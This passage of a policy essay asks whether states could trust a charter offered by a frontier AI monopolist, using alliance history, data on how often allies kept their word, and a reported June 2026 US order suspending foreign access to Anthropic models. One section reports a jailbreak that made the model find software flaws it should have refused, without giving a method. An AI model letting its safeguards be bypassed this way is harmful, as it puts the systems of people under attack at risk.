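Allies therefore look beyond the treaty text for evidence that the United States would defend them. American troops stationed in Germany, Japan and South Korea would probably die in any invasion, and a president would find it hard to ignore their deaths. These troops are an installment cost in Quek's scheme, and they also tie the hands of whoever is president if an attack comes.

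### Autonomy in exchange for protection

David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) explains why a state might accept such an arrangement. Lake argues that states are not all formally equal, because many weaker ones have accepted a dominant state's authority over part of their affairs in exchange for protection and order. They obey some of its wishes because they regard them as legitimate, much as citizens pay taxes without direct force. The degree of authority varies, from states that merely negotiate with each other to protectorates that have handed over their foreign policy.

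Lake measured American authority over other countries' security by how many American troops they hosted and how few allies they had that were not also American allies. Countries that ranked high on these measures used the American guarantee to save money, spending a smaller share of their income on defense, and were more likely to join wars that the United States led. Waltz's theory implies the opposite, since a state that depends on someone else's protection should try to reduce that dependence.

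In Lake's bargain, however, authority lasts only while the weaker states think they gain from it, so the dominant state has to show that it will not abuse its position. If they withdraw their consent, it would have to rule them by force, which takes more resources. That burden would restrain a monopolist less if machines did its policing.

West Germany's decision to give up nuclear weapons is less clear evidence of trust than it seems. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied the country's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally, as well as guarantee its security, to stop it from seeking nuclear weapons. A common theory holds that the guarantee alone is enough.

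West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, which left open the possibility of getting them elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958 it secretly agreed with France and Italy to develop them together, but de Gaulle ended the project. It then hoped for a share in a joint NATO nuclear force, and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in November 1969. In a 2016 review, the political scientist Nicholas Miller explains Gerzhoy's reasoning that an endangered ally will stay interested in the bomb because it can never be fully confident of its protector, now or in the future. On this reasoning, the protector has to threaten to leave while also assuring the ally that obedience will bring protection.

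South Korea's history is similar. Its government began a secret nuclear program after President Nixon withdrew an American division in 1971, and backed down when the United States threatened to reconsider the whole relationship. Taiwan closed its own secret program under American pressure in 1988, eight years after its defense treaty with the United States ended.

Coercion does not fully explain West Germany's decision. Willy Brandt, who signed the treaty within weeks of becoming chancellor, wanted better relations with Eastern Europe and had his own reasons to renounce the bomb. But if Gerzhoy is even partly right, these governments gave up the weapons because they valued the protection they already had more than a bomb they might not finish in time, not simply because they decided a promise was good enough. A frontier AI monopolist could get signatures on a charter in the same way, by threatening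 to withhold AI from those who refused.

### New York for Paris

Charles de Gaulle, the French president, did not think France could rely on the American promise. By 1961 the Soviet Union could hit American cities with missiles, so an American president who used nuclear weapons to save Paris might lose New York. De Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would make that trade. France had already tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960, and in March 1966 it withdrew from NATO's integrated military command but stayed in the alliance.

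Realists often cite France as a state that took their advice. But the advice was less risky for France to follow because an invading Soviet army would have had to fight through West Germany, and the American troops there, before it reached the French border. Badalassi and Gloriant's *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence* (2022) describes the full independence that the bomb seemed to restore as partly an illusion. France had added its own deterrent to the American one, and would have been less secure if the American one had disappeared. Most of the other European allies shared de Gaulle's doubts to some degree and still chose not to build a bomb.

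His particular doubt would also not apply to a monopolist with a decisive strategic advantage, which could defend Paris without putting New York at risk because no attacker could retaliate. Its guarantee against other states would be more believable than any the United States has given, but France would have to worry about what the monopolist itself might do.

Ukraine's experience is closer to that problem. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, and Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and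 launched a full invasion in 2022.

The memorandum is weak evidence against alliances, since neither Washington nor London had promised to fight, but it is much better evidence about charters. Russia, which broke the promise, was also the state Ukraine most needed protection from, and it had become stronger and changed its leader since signing. Patell and Guest think these same two shifts would undermine a monopolist's promise. Ukraine might not have been able to keep the weapons anyway, because it could not yet launch them and would have faced pressure from both Russia and the West. Giving them up may have been its leaders' best option in 1994, but the promise they received in return did not protect Ukraine.

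### How often allies keep their word

Political scientists have tried to measure how often allies kept their promises when war broke out. Their estimates range from 14 to 75 percent.

Two studies in the 1980s found that allies kept their promises in only 27 and 23 percent of cases. They counted every alliance whose members went to war, including alliances that had promised only to consult or stay neutral. Brett Ashley Leeds and her colleagues read the treaties to see what each state had agreed to do and in what circumstances. When India attacked Pakistan in 1971, for example, the American promise under the Southeast Asian defense treaty did not apply, because it covered only communist aggression. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds estimated that allies kept their promises in about 75 percent of cases.

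In 2018, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied similar rules to a period extended to 2003 and got a much lower figure. The newest estimate, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), uses updated data and lies between the two.

| Study | Period | Alliances counted | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 1816–1944 | Those whose specific terms applied | About 75% |
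| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | All types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defense pacts | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Mostly defense pacts | 14% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Those that a war brought into force | About 67% |

The drop after 1945 has several causes, and some have little to do with broken promises. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, an ally counts as joining a war only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. Under that rule, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 counts as an American violation. China fired nearly half a million shells at islands that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. The United States sent Taiwan artillery and air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply ships and landed howitzers that could fire nuclear shells, and Taiwan kept the islands. Storm argues that such support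 deserves some credit because it may end a crisis before the ally has to fight.

El Salvador and Honduras fought each other in the Football War of 1969, when the United States had promised to defend both. The data record two American violations because two treaties applied. They also wrongly list New Zealand as an ally that stayed out of the Korean War, because of a gap in the source data.

The same groups of states also appear repeatedly. Storm's post-1945 list labels 14 cases as multilateral, all of them violations, and seven involve the Arab League. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds likewise find that a small number of closely related cases drive the low postwar figure for multilateral alliances. They still think the decline raises unanswered questions.

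Selection bias is the hardest problem to correct. A promise enters the data only when someone starts a war despite it, so a guarantee that deters every attacker never counts as a success. Wars tested 53 percent of the defense alliances that existed before 1945 but only 19 percent of those that existed afterwards. NATO is missing from the postwar cases. Its members have invoked Article 5 only once, after the September 11 attacks, which the data exclude because a terrorist group carried them out. Neither 14 nor 75 percent is a good estimate of how likely the United States would be to defend Poland against an invasion.

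A rate of two thirds would be more than enough for the middle power in the earlier example, which needed to be 38 percent sure that the charter would hold, but not for the great power, which needed to be 85 percent sure. The comparison is rough, because most of the promises in the data were promises to fight for someone else, which is expensive and dangerous. A charter would mainly require the monopolist to refrain from using its power, which might be easier.

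Leeds argues that states usually sign treaties they intend to keep, and that violations tend to follow later changes in a state's power or political institutions. Great powers and non-democracies break their promises more often, because they lose less by doing so. A frontier AI monopolist would be a great power whose strength kept growing after it signed, so it would be among the less reliable allies on both counts.

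A democratic monopolist might be a more reliable protector, but researchers disagree about how much democracy helps. The University of California research institute IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* challenges the usual view that democracies are more dependable allies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. Poland still raised its military budget by 60 percent and asked for American nuclear weapons on its soil.

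### When the protector is also the danger

The American guarantee protects Japan from China, Russia and North Korea, whereas an AI charter would have to protect Japan from the monopolist. This weakens the comparison, because a protector that defends an ally against a common enemy also protects itself. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how American governments in the first decade of the Cold War hoped to build up France and West Germany and bring their own troops home, but failed. No treaty clause required the troops to stay. They probably stayed because the United States did not want the Soviet Union to dominate Western Europe. A monopolist with no serious rival would lack this reason to keep its partners safe.

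A defender of the monopoly can reasonably reply that several American allies have always been at the mercy of the United States as well as under its protection. For more than a century, Canada has had no way to stop an American invasion, and for most of that time it has worried little about one. It has been safe because invading it would be costly and unpopular and would bring the United States little that trade does not already provide. An overwhelmingly stronger neighbor can therefore show restraint for generations, even when the weaker country cannot enforce it.

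Protectors have sometimes used force against their own allies. In 1956 the Soviet Union invaded Hungary to stop it from leaving the Soviet bloc. The United States sent troops into the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Panama in 1989, although both countries belonged to the Rio Pact, the defense treaty of the Americas. All three were small neighbors that no rival power was willing to defend. These few cases do not prove a rule, and the United States has not invaded Canada, another neighbor, since the two became allies. But they suggest that an alliance protects a state less well from its protector when the state has no other power to turn to.

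Allies of the United States also have four kinds of insurance that a charter might not preserve.

Allies that rely on American protection also keep their own armed forces. South Korea has about half a million people in uniform, enough to make any invasion slow and bloody. A charter could let every state keep its army. Those armies would still matter if the monopolist had only a modest lead, but they would by definition be useless against a monopolist with a decisive strategic advantage.

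When France left NATO's military command in 1966, it had its own army and nuclear weapons. A frontier AI monopoly's charter could include a similar right to leave, but a state that had obeyed a ban on frontier development for ten years would leave with ten-year-old AI. The right also matters to allies that never use it, because a protector has more reason to reassure a partner that could do without its protection. The monopolist would therefore have less reason to be considerate as the option to leave lost its value.

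Under a monopoly, nobody else could offer frontier AI, but another nuclear power could still offer protection if its second-strike capability survived. Indonesia, for example, might ask China to deter an American monopolist on its behalf. It would then have to ask whether China would risk Shanghai for Jakarta, as de Gaulle asked whether the United States would risk New York for Paris.

An ally's usefulness gives its protector a reason to defend it, but that reason would last only while the monopolist still needed foreign bases, markets and chipmaking equipment. Usefulness already explains much of Washington's interest in its allies. *The US-Japan Alliance under Trump 2.0* (Liff, 2026) reports that Americans now widely regard Japan as their most important partner in Asia because they need help deterring China and securing supply chains. A 2025 report from the Carnegie Endowment notes that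 experts close to both American parties stress the concrete benefits that allies bring. The Asan Institute, a research organization in Seoul, finds that the United States, in recent strategy documents, judges allies by whether they carry a fair share of the burden. This favors Japan as long as it has something to contribute.

A young monopoly would therefore resemble an American alliance in several ways, so the long record of allies relying on American protection would be a fair guide to it. The resemblance would fade as the monopolist's lead grew, because a large enough lead would weaken all these protections at about the same time. The fourth step is too strong if it forbids all reliance on unenforceable promises. A more defensible version would forbid relying on a promise from the state that threatens you when you would have no remedy if it broke that promise.

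### American protection in 2025 and 2026

In early March 2025, days after an argument between President Trump and President Zelensky at the White House, the United States stopped sending Ukraine weapons and sharing intelligence with it. Ukraine used that intelligence to aim its long-range missiles and to warn its cities of incoming ones. On March 11, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States then resumed both kinds of help.

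Ukraine had no American defense treaty, so the pause broke no formal guarantee. But it showed how quickly a protector can make a dependent country obey, without using force and in the middle of a war. It also showed the value of having an alternative, since Ukraine had other partners with satellites. In January 2026 President Macron said that France was by then providing two thirds of Ukraine's foreign intelligence. Outsiders cannot check this figure, and France could not replace every American satellite.

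The dispute over Greenland shows that a protector can become a threat. Trump demanded the island, which belongs to Denmark, a founding member of NATO, and said that "one way or the other, we're going to have Greenland". According to ABC News' *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026), the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American takeover would end the alliance. Article 5 would offer Denmark little help against such an attack, because the attacker would be NATO's strongest member.

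Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed a settlement in September 2026 that reaffirms Danish sovereignty and allows new American bases at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. The United States can seek more sites, and if the parties do not agree on the details within 90 days, the dispute goes to ministers. Percival (2026) reports in *Trump secures Greenland military deal* that the deal has no expiry date and that the parties can change it only by mutual agreement. The deal also gives Washington a say over sensitive foreign investments. If Greenland becomes independent, it will have to stay in NATO and take over the existing defense obligations.

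Greenland's parliament approved the agreement without opposition on November 3, and Denmark's approved it 109 to 0 on November 19, according to Inquisitr's *Denmark's parliament backs US-Greenland security pact 109-0* (2026). The agreement takes effect when Denmark and Greenland formally notify Washington.

Both sides of the argument can use this outcome. Denmark kept its territory against a country it could not fight, which suggests that a weak ally is not helpless even when its protector turns on it. European partners helped by holding exercises on the island and giving it money, and Washington could get most of the military access it wanted without a conquest. But Denmark and Greenland accepted permanent limits on what they may decide for themselves, and they received no new means of enforcing the promise of sovereignty. When reporters asked Trump at the signing whether an American acquisition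 was now ruled out, he did not answer. Under Mearsheimer's broad definition of survival, which includes political autonomy, Greenland gave up part of its survival in the deal.

European governments have responded to such worries partly by looking for a second nuclear protector. In March 2026 Macron offered European allies a larger role in French nuclear deterrence, under the name "forward deterrence". France and Germany created a panel to discuss it, apparently with the Trump administration's tacit approval (Höller 2026, *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*). Talks with Poland began in July and with Finland in October, according to Savenko (2026) on the Russian site Pronedra. By late October the initiative had ten European partners. EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026) describes an exercise that month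 in which British fighters joined French jets on a simulated nuclear mission.

The French president alone would still decide whether to use France's nuclear weapons. A German chancellor who doubts that the United States would risk New York to defend Berlin now has to ask whether France would risk Paris. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the French plan as a valuable contribution that depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing. In *Macron's Nuclear Gamble*, Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz (2026) worry that French politics could undo the plan, and France elects a new president in 2027. In *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing: A Plan* (2026), Aylin Matlé notes that German troops will join a French nuclear exercise for the first time this year, but finds that Europeans still lack a shared idea of how they would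 respond in a crisis.

So the Europeans are spreading their trust over more than one protector, and few of them are moving towards complete self-help. Britain and Poland have signed a defense treaty with each other, and Engelsberg Ideas' *How America's allies can preserve the West* describes this as part of a wider pattern. America's core allies in Asia have not hedged against it either, despite their sharper doubts, according to The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order*. These governments' behavior matches what Carney recommended at Davos but conflicts with a strict reading of the fourth step.

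South Koreans are more inclined to want a bomb. In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults in late August 2026, 65 percent favored their country having its own nuclear weapons and 30 percent opposed it, Kim (2026) reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. The poll came shortly after a large annual exercise with American forces, which Trump had ordered sharply reduced, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk (2026). A second survey, which n-tv's *Weniger Südkoreaner sind für Vereinigung mit Nordkorea* (2026) covered in September, also found majority support for a bomb.

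Poll respondents don't bear the consequences of the policy they support, however, and South Korea's government has not adopted it. The government is instead seeking nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. Gerzhoy's account suggests that it may be cautious partly because the United States, which protects South Korea, could punish it for building a bomb. In a poll covered by The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026), 58 percent of Americans supported the submarines but 71 percent opposed South Korean nuclear weapons. South Korea's restraint also may not last. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports an American survey which found that if either Japan or South Korea acquired nuclear weapons, support for doing the same could rise quickly in the other.

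South Korea can wait to build nuclear weapons because it will still be able to build them later. It has reactors, missiles and skilled engineers, and could probably build a bomb within a few years if the American guarantee collapsed. A country that had closed its frontier AI program under a charter could not count on catching up so quickly.

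## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to American models

American allies now depend on the United States for frontier AI as well as for defense. In June 2026, an order from one American cabinet secretary cut off their access to two of the strongest models within hours. The episode shows how a government that controls frontier AI may treat friendly countries that have none.

### From Project Glasswing to the order of June 12

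In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Within weeks the organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body to take part, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). 9to5Mac, citing the Financial Times, listed NATO and Samsung among the new partners.

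On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

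Lutnick's order covered only the two new models. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which should have included Mythos Preview, an older model it had offered to foreign partners ten days earlier. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) is less clear on this, describing ENISA both as still negotiating for access and as losing it. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and, according to the same article, was told there was "zero chance".

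### The reported jailbreak

Lutnick acted because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that it was supposed to leave alone. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary, and the order followed about a day later (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

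The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that the government imposed controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, that the technique exposed a few minor flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and published the results. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tried could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order took a good deal away from America's friends without denying its adversaries anything they didn't already have.

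Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment of Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The evidence doesn't settle whether punishment was the motive, but this hardly matters for the allies. They lost the models over either a security worry about one product or a quarrel in Washington, and they had no part in either.

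### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two export control powers. One is a law that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

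It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

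The government's best reply probably relies on distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If that works well enough, giving someone access slowly gives them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the existing rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but handing over the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible on its face but thinks it is far from clear that remote use is an export.

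Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter what his legal authority and evidence were and whether he had followed the review process that the law sets out for controls on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on June 23. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

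Americans brought these challenges because they had lost access to the models too. Lutnick's order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. If it had been able to, American customers would have kept their access and had much less to complain about, and foreign governments would have had fewer allies in Washington. A monopolist that planned ahead could build in this sorting from the start.

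### The return of access

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026) in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, and all were American. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", in a letter quoted by Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

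That same day OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release. About 20 organizations got access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. Both leading American developers were now holding back their newest models, one under a legal order from the administration and the other at its request.

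Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | The public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | More than 100 American organizations |
| From July 1 | The public worldwide | The approved American organizations, with foreign partners still waiting |

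The usual figure of 18 days understates the delay for foreign institutions that wanted the stronger model. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on July 1 the European Commission still hoped to get Mythos through Project Glasswing and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU also had a delegation in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

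Anthropic made concessions to get the suspension lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also promised American officials earlier access to future models, computing power for their tests and staff to work alongside them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Foreign governments took no part in this agreement and gained no right to a warning before another suspension.

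### Protests from allies

The European Commission's first public response was mild. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on June 14 that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Politicians outside the Commission were blunter. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that other people can unplug infrastructure they control. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, linked the loss of access to defense, arguing that the most capable models now help decide who wins wars. Both remarks appear in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

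Anthropic was willing to serve these customers, but the decision was no longer its to make, so the EU had to negotiate with the White House. Diplomats told The Jerusalem Post that national representatives at the G7 summit in France in mid-June discussed with American officials a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* found that the summit produced nothing conclusive. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help apply common standards instead of having rules imposed on them. His complaint was about procedure, so an ally could make it even if every restriction were sensible.

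Some of what followed had other causes. On June 3, nine days before the order, the Commission had published a plan to triple Europe's data center capacity. But the suspension gave such plans more urgency and foreign developers a selling point. Lawfare noted that the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

### Pax Silica and the Ankara summit

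While both models were still unavailable in Europe, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. A senior Commission official traveled to the United States on June 23 to sign it, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The Commission announced the signature two days later in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

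On a strict reading of self-help, this was a strange time for the EU to move closer to Washington, but it had been preparing to join Pax Silica before June 12 and gave up little by signing, since the declaration is not legally binding. Agence Europe reported that, in return, the Commission would ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. Critics cited in The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* think membership ties Europe to technology and export rules that Washington designed. The opposing view is that Europe cannot make enough advanced chips itself and will have more influence from inside.

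Pax Silica had already given its earlier members little protection. Britain, Japan and South Korea joined before the order, but Lutnick made no exception for them. When The National asked about the contradiction, a State Department official replied that American dominance in technology is compatible with protecting critical technologies (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of the agreement, said that Washington released its strongest models carefully to protect friends and partners from attacks. His argument is reasonable for delaying a public release but weaker for keeping a defensive tool from an ally's own security agency.

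NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after Fable 5 returned. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, predicted that access would worry the allies but barely appear on the agenda, and the final text supports this. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* calls the allies' commitment to collective defense "ironclad" and mentions AI once, to say that the alliance is "adopting powerful AI models". It does not say where the models would come from or whether the supplier could withdraw them.

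The European allies' lack of public protest is poor evidence that they were content, because governments that depend on a protector for their defense have reason to be polite to it about everything else. Their main unspoken aims were to avoid a public argument with the United States and to look united, according to ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026). Some may have thought the problem solved, and others may have feared that complaining would do them more harm than good.

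### What a hosted model leaves behind

A country can stockpile oil, missiles or spare parts in case a supplier stops selling, but not a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. When Anthropic switched its models off without warning in June, customers kept only the work they had already done with them. Flaws that Glasswing partners had repaired stayed repaired, but anyone using Mythos 5 to look for new ones had to stop or switch to a weaker model. This supports the part of the self-help argument about dependence.

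The suspension was also milder than a monopolist's refusal would be because customers could still use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Chinese models were available to anyone whom Washington refused. Competition between American companies offered limited protection, since the same government could restrict them all, as it showed with GPT-5.6. The main protection for users was that the next-best models were nearly as good. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. A charter that reserved frontier work for one developer would prevent that, so a country that lost access would have only old models to use.

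In June 2026 the administration also imposed conditions on Anthropic but asked for no concessions from its allies, including Britain and the EU. By contrast, when it paused intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025, it resumed the help once Ukraine had accepted an American ceasefire proposal. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that the United States would use AI to extract concessions from its friends. It is better evidence that officials dealing with a problem of their own may not consider what their allies will lose. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) likewise emphasizes how unpredictable the policy was.

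In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) expects restrictions to become more aggressive if progress speeds up and the best models pull far ahead of cheap alternatives, because national security agencies will have more to protect. The essay presents this as one of four possible futures. In that future, the next suspension could last much longer than the 18 days of the June one.

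### Denied access and attack

The self-help argument mainly concerns the danger that a monopolist would use frontier AI against a state that has none. In June 2026 the United States stopped allies from using a model, but it did not use one against them. A country that lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 was in the same position as on June 8, the day before the model's release, with the same army, power grid and banks.

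As a rough comparison, the outsider in the earlier example lost 3.15 of the 4 that a kept charter was worth when the monopolist betrayed it. An outsider that lost the whole benefit of 0.4 a year for 18 days would lose about 0.02, less than a hundredth as much. A state should be able to tolerate many such interruptions but not one betrayal, and the number of harmless interruptions it has been through is little evidence of how likely a betrayal is.

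The two dangers arise together in computer security, where the same model is useful to defenders and attackers. If a hostile government had a model like Mythos and its victim had lost access to it, the victim would be easier to attack. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Those adversaries are much closer to the position that the self-help argument describes than Britain or Germany was in June, because they have no authorized access to the model and the state that controls it is reportedly using it against them.

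Restored access would not solve this problem either, because a state can use a hosted model against third parties but not safely against the host. A Japanese agency that scanned its military software with an American model would be showing the code to a company that must obey American orders, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. If the United States were the attacker, it could also switch the model off on the first day. Even a charter that promised every member permanent access could leave them all exposed to the monopolist. A copy of the weights on Japan's own computers would be a much better safeguard, although it would start to fall behind once the monopolist stopped sending new versions.

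## What states can do instead of trusting

To keep up after a cutoff, Japan would have to build frontier models itself. Under the self-help argument, every state should do this, but it makes sense only for a state that can build them and has no cheaper protection.

Most states cannot follow the advice to rely on themselves. American developers produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight, according to South Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). South Korea is one of the strongest middle powers in AI, but its models still fall short of the best American and Chinese ones. Costa Rica cannot follow the advice at all. If it refused the charter without an alternative, it would be as exposed as before and would lose whatever the charter offered.

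### What a joint frontier model would cost

Middle powers could pool their money to build a frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, an essay from the weekend when Washington cut off Fable 5, Leicht (2026) estimates that a group of democracies could do this for about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centers to hold them | $275–300 billion |
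| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude, and some of the details are imprecise. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost less than $5 billion even at his top rate of $8 million a year each. The difference hardly matters because chips and data centers make up more than half the total cost.

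Leicht thinks the most likely first members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. $125 billion a year would be about half a percent of their combined income. They could afford that, but it is far more than they spend now. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for large AI data centers with up to €10 billion of public money, hoping to attract another €20 billion from investors. Together, these sums would be about 7 percent of Leicht's total. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, though much of that pays for serving billions of customers, which a research project would not have to do.

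Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June that a country that wants to be certain needs its own frontier system. Every other strategy is a bet, for instance that Washington will prove reliable or that cheap models will catch up. But he expects that the project will not happen. He thinks no treasury would happily pay its share of such a speculative venture, and governments tend to recognize the need for it months too late. The project would also depend on the United States early on, which is another obstacle.

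The project would need American chips, and Washington could forbid their sale. Washington has allowed some chip sales to China, partly because it feared that China would otherwise learn to make its own. Europe could not learn to make its own within five years, so Washington would risk less by refusing to sell to it. The project would also need American coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, because these already do much of the work in leading laboratories. Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones. The United States could also retaliate in other ways, such as imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence about Ukraine.

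Washington could also draw members away one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data centers and an exemption from export controls in return for staying out. He would therefore make members pay most of their share at the start, with no refund if they left.

This is Powell's commitment problem with the roles reversed. The coalition would be the rising side, and the United States would have a reason to stop it while that was still easy. Leicht hopes American officials will not take the project seriously until it is too late to stop, but that would be hard to achieve while publicly persuading a dozen or more parliaments to pay for it. He reckons that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, bringing the price to around $600 billion by December 2026.

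Others are more hopeful. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) agrees that mid-sized economies cannot close the gap through national efforts alone, and therefore argues for a partnership. Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises his essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. Even an unfinished project could have some value, because a middle power can demand better terms from a monopolist when its own project is more likely to succeed.

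A joint model would not satisfy a strict reading of self-help, since Canada would have to trust its partners not to shut it out of a system running in France or Spain. That trust is easier to justify than trust in a monopolist, because the members would be closer in strength and would continue to need one another. Institutionalists expect rules to work under those conditions.

### Supply chains and data centers

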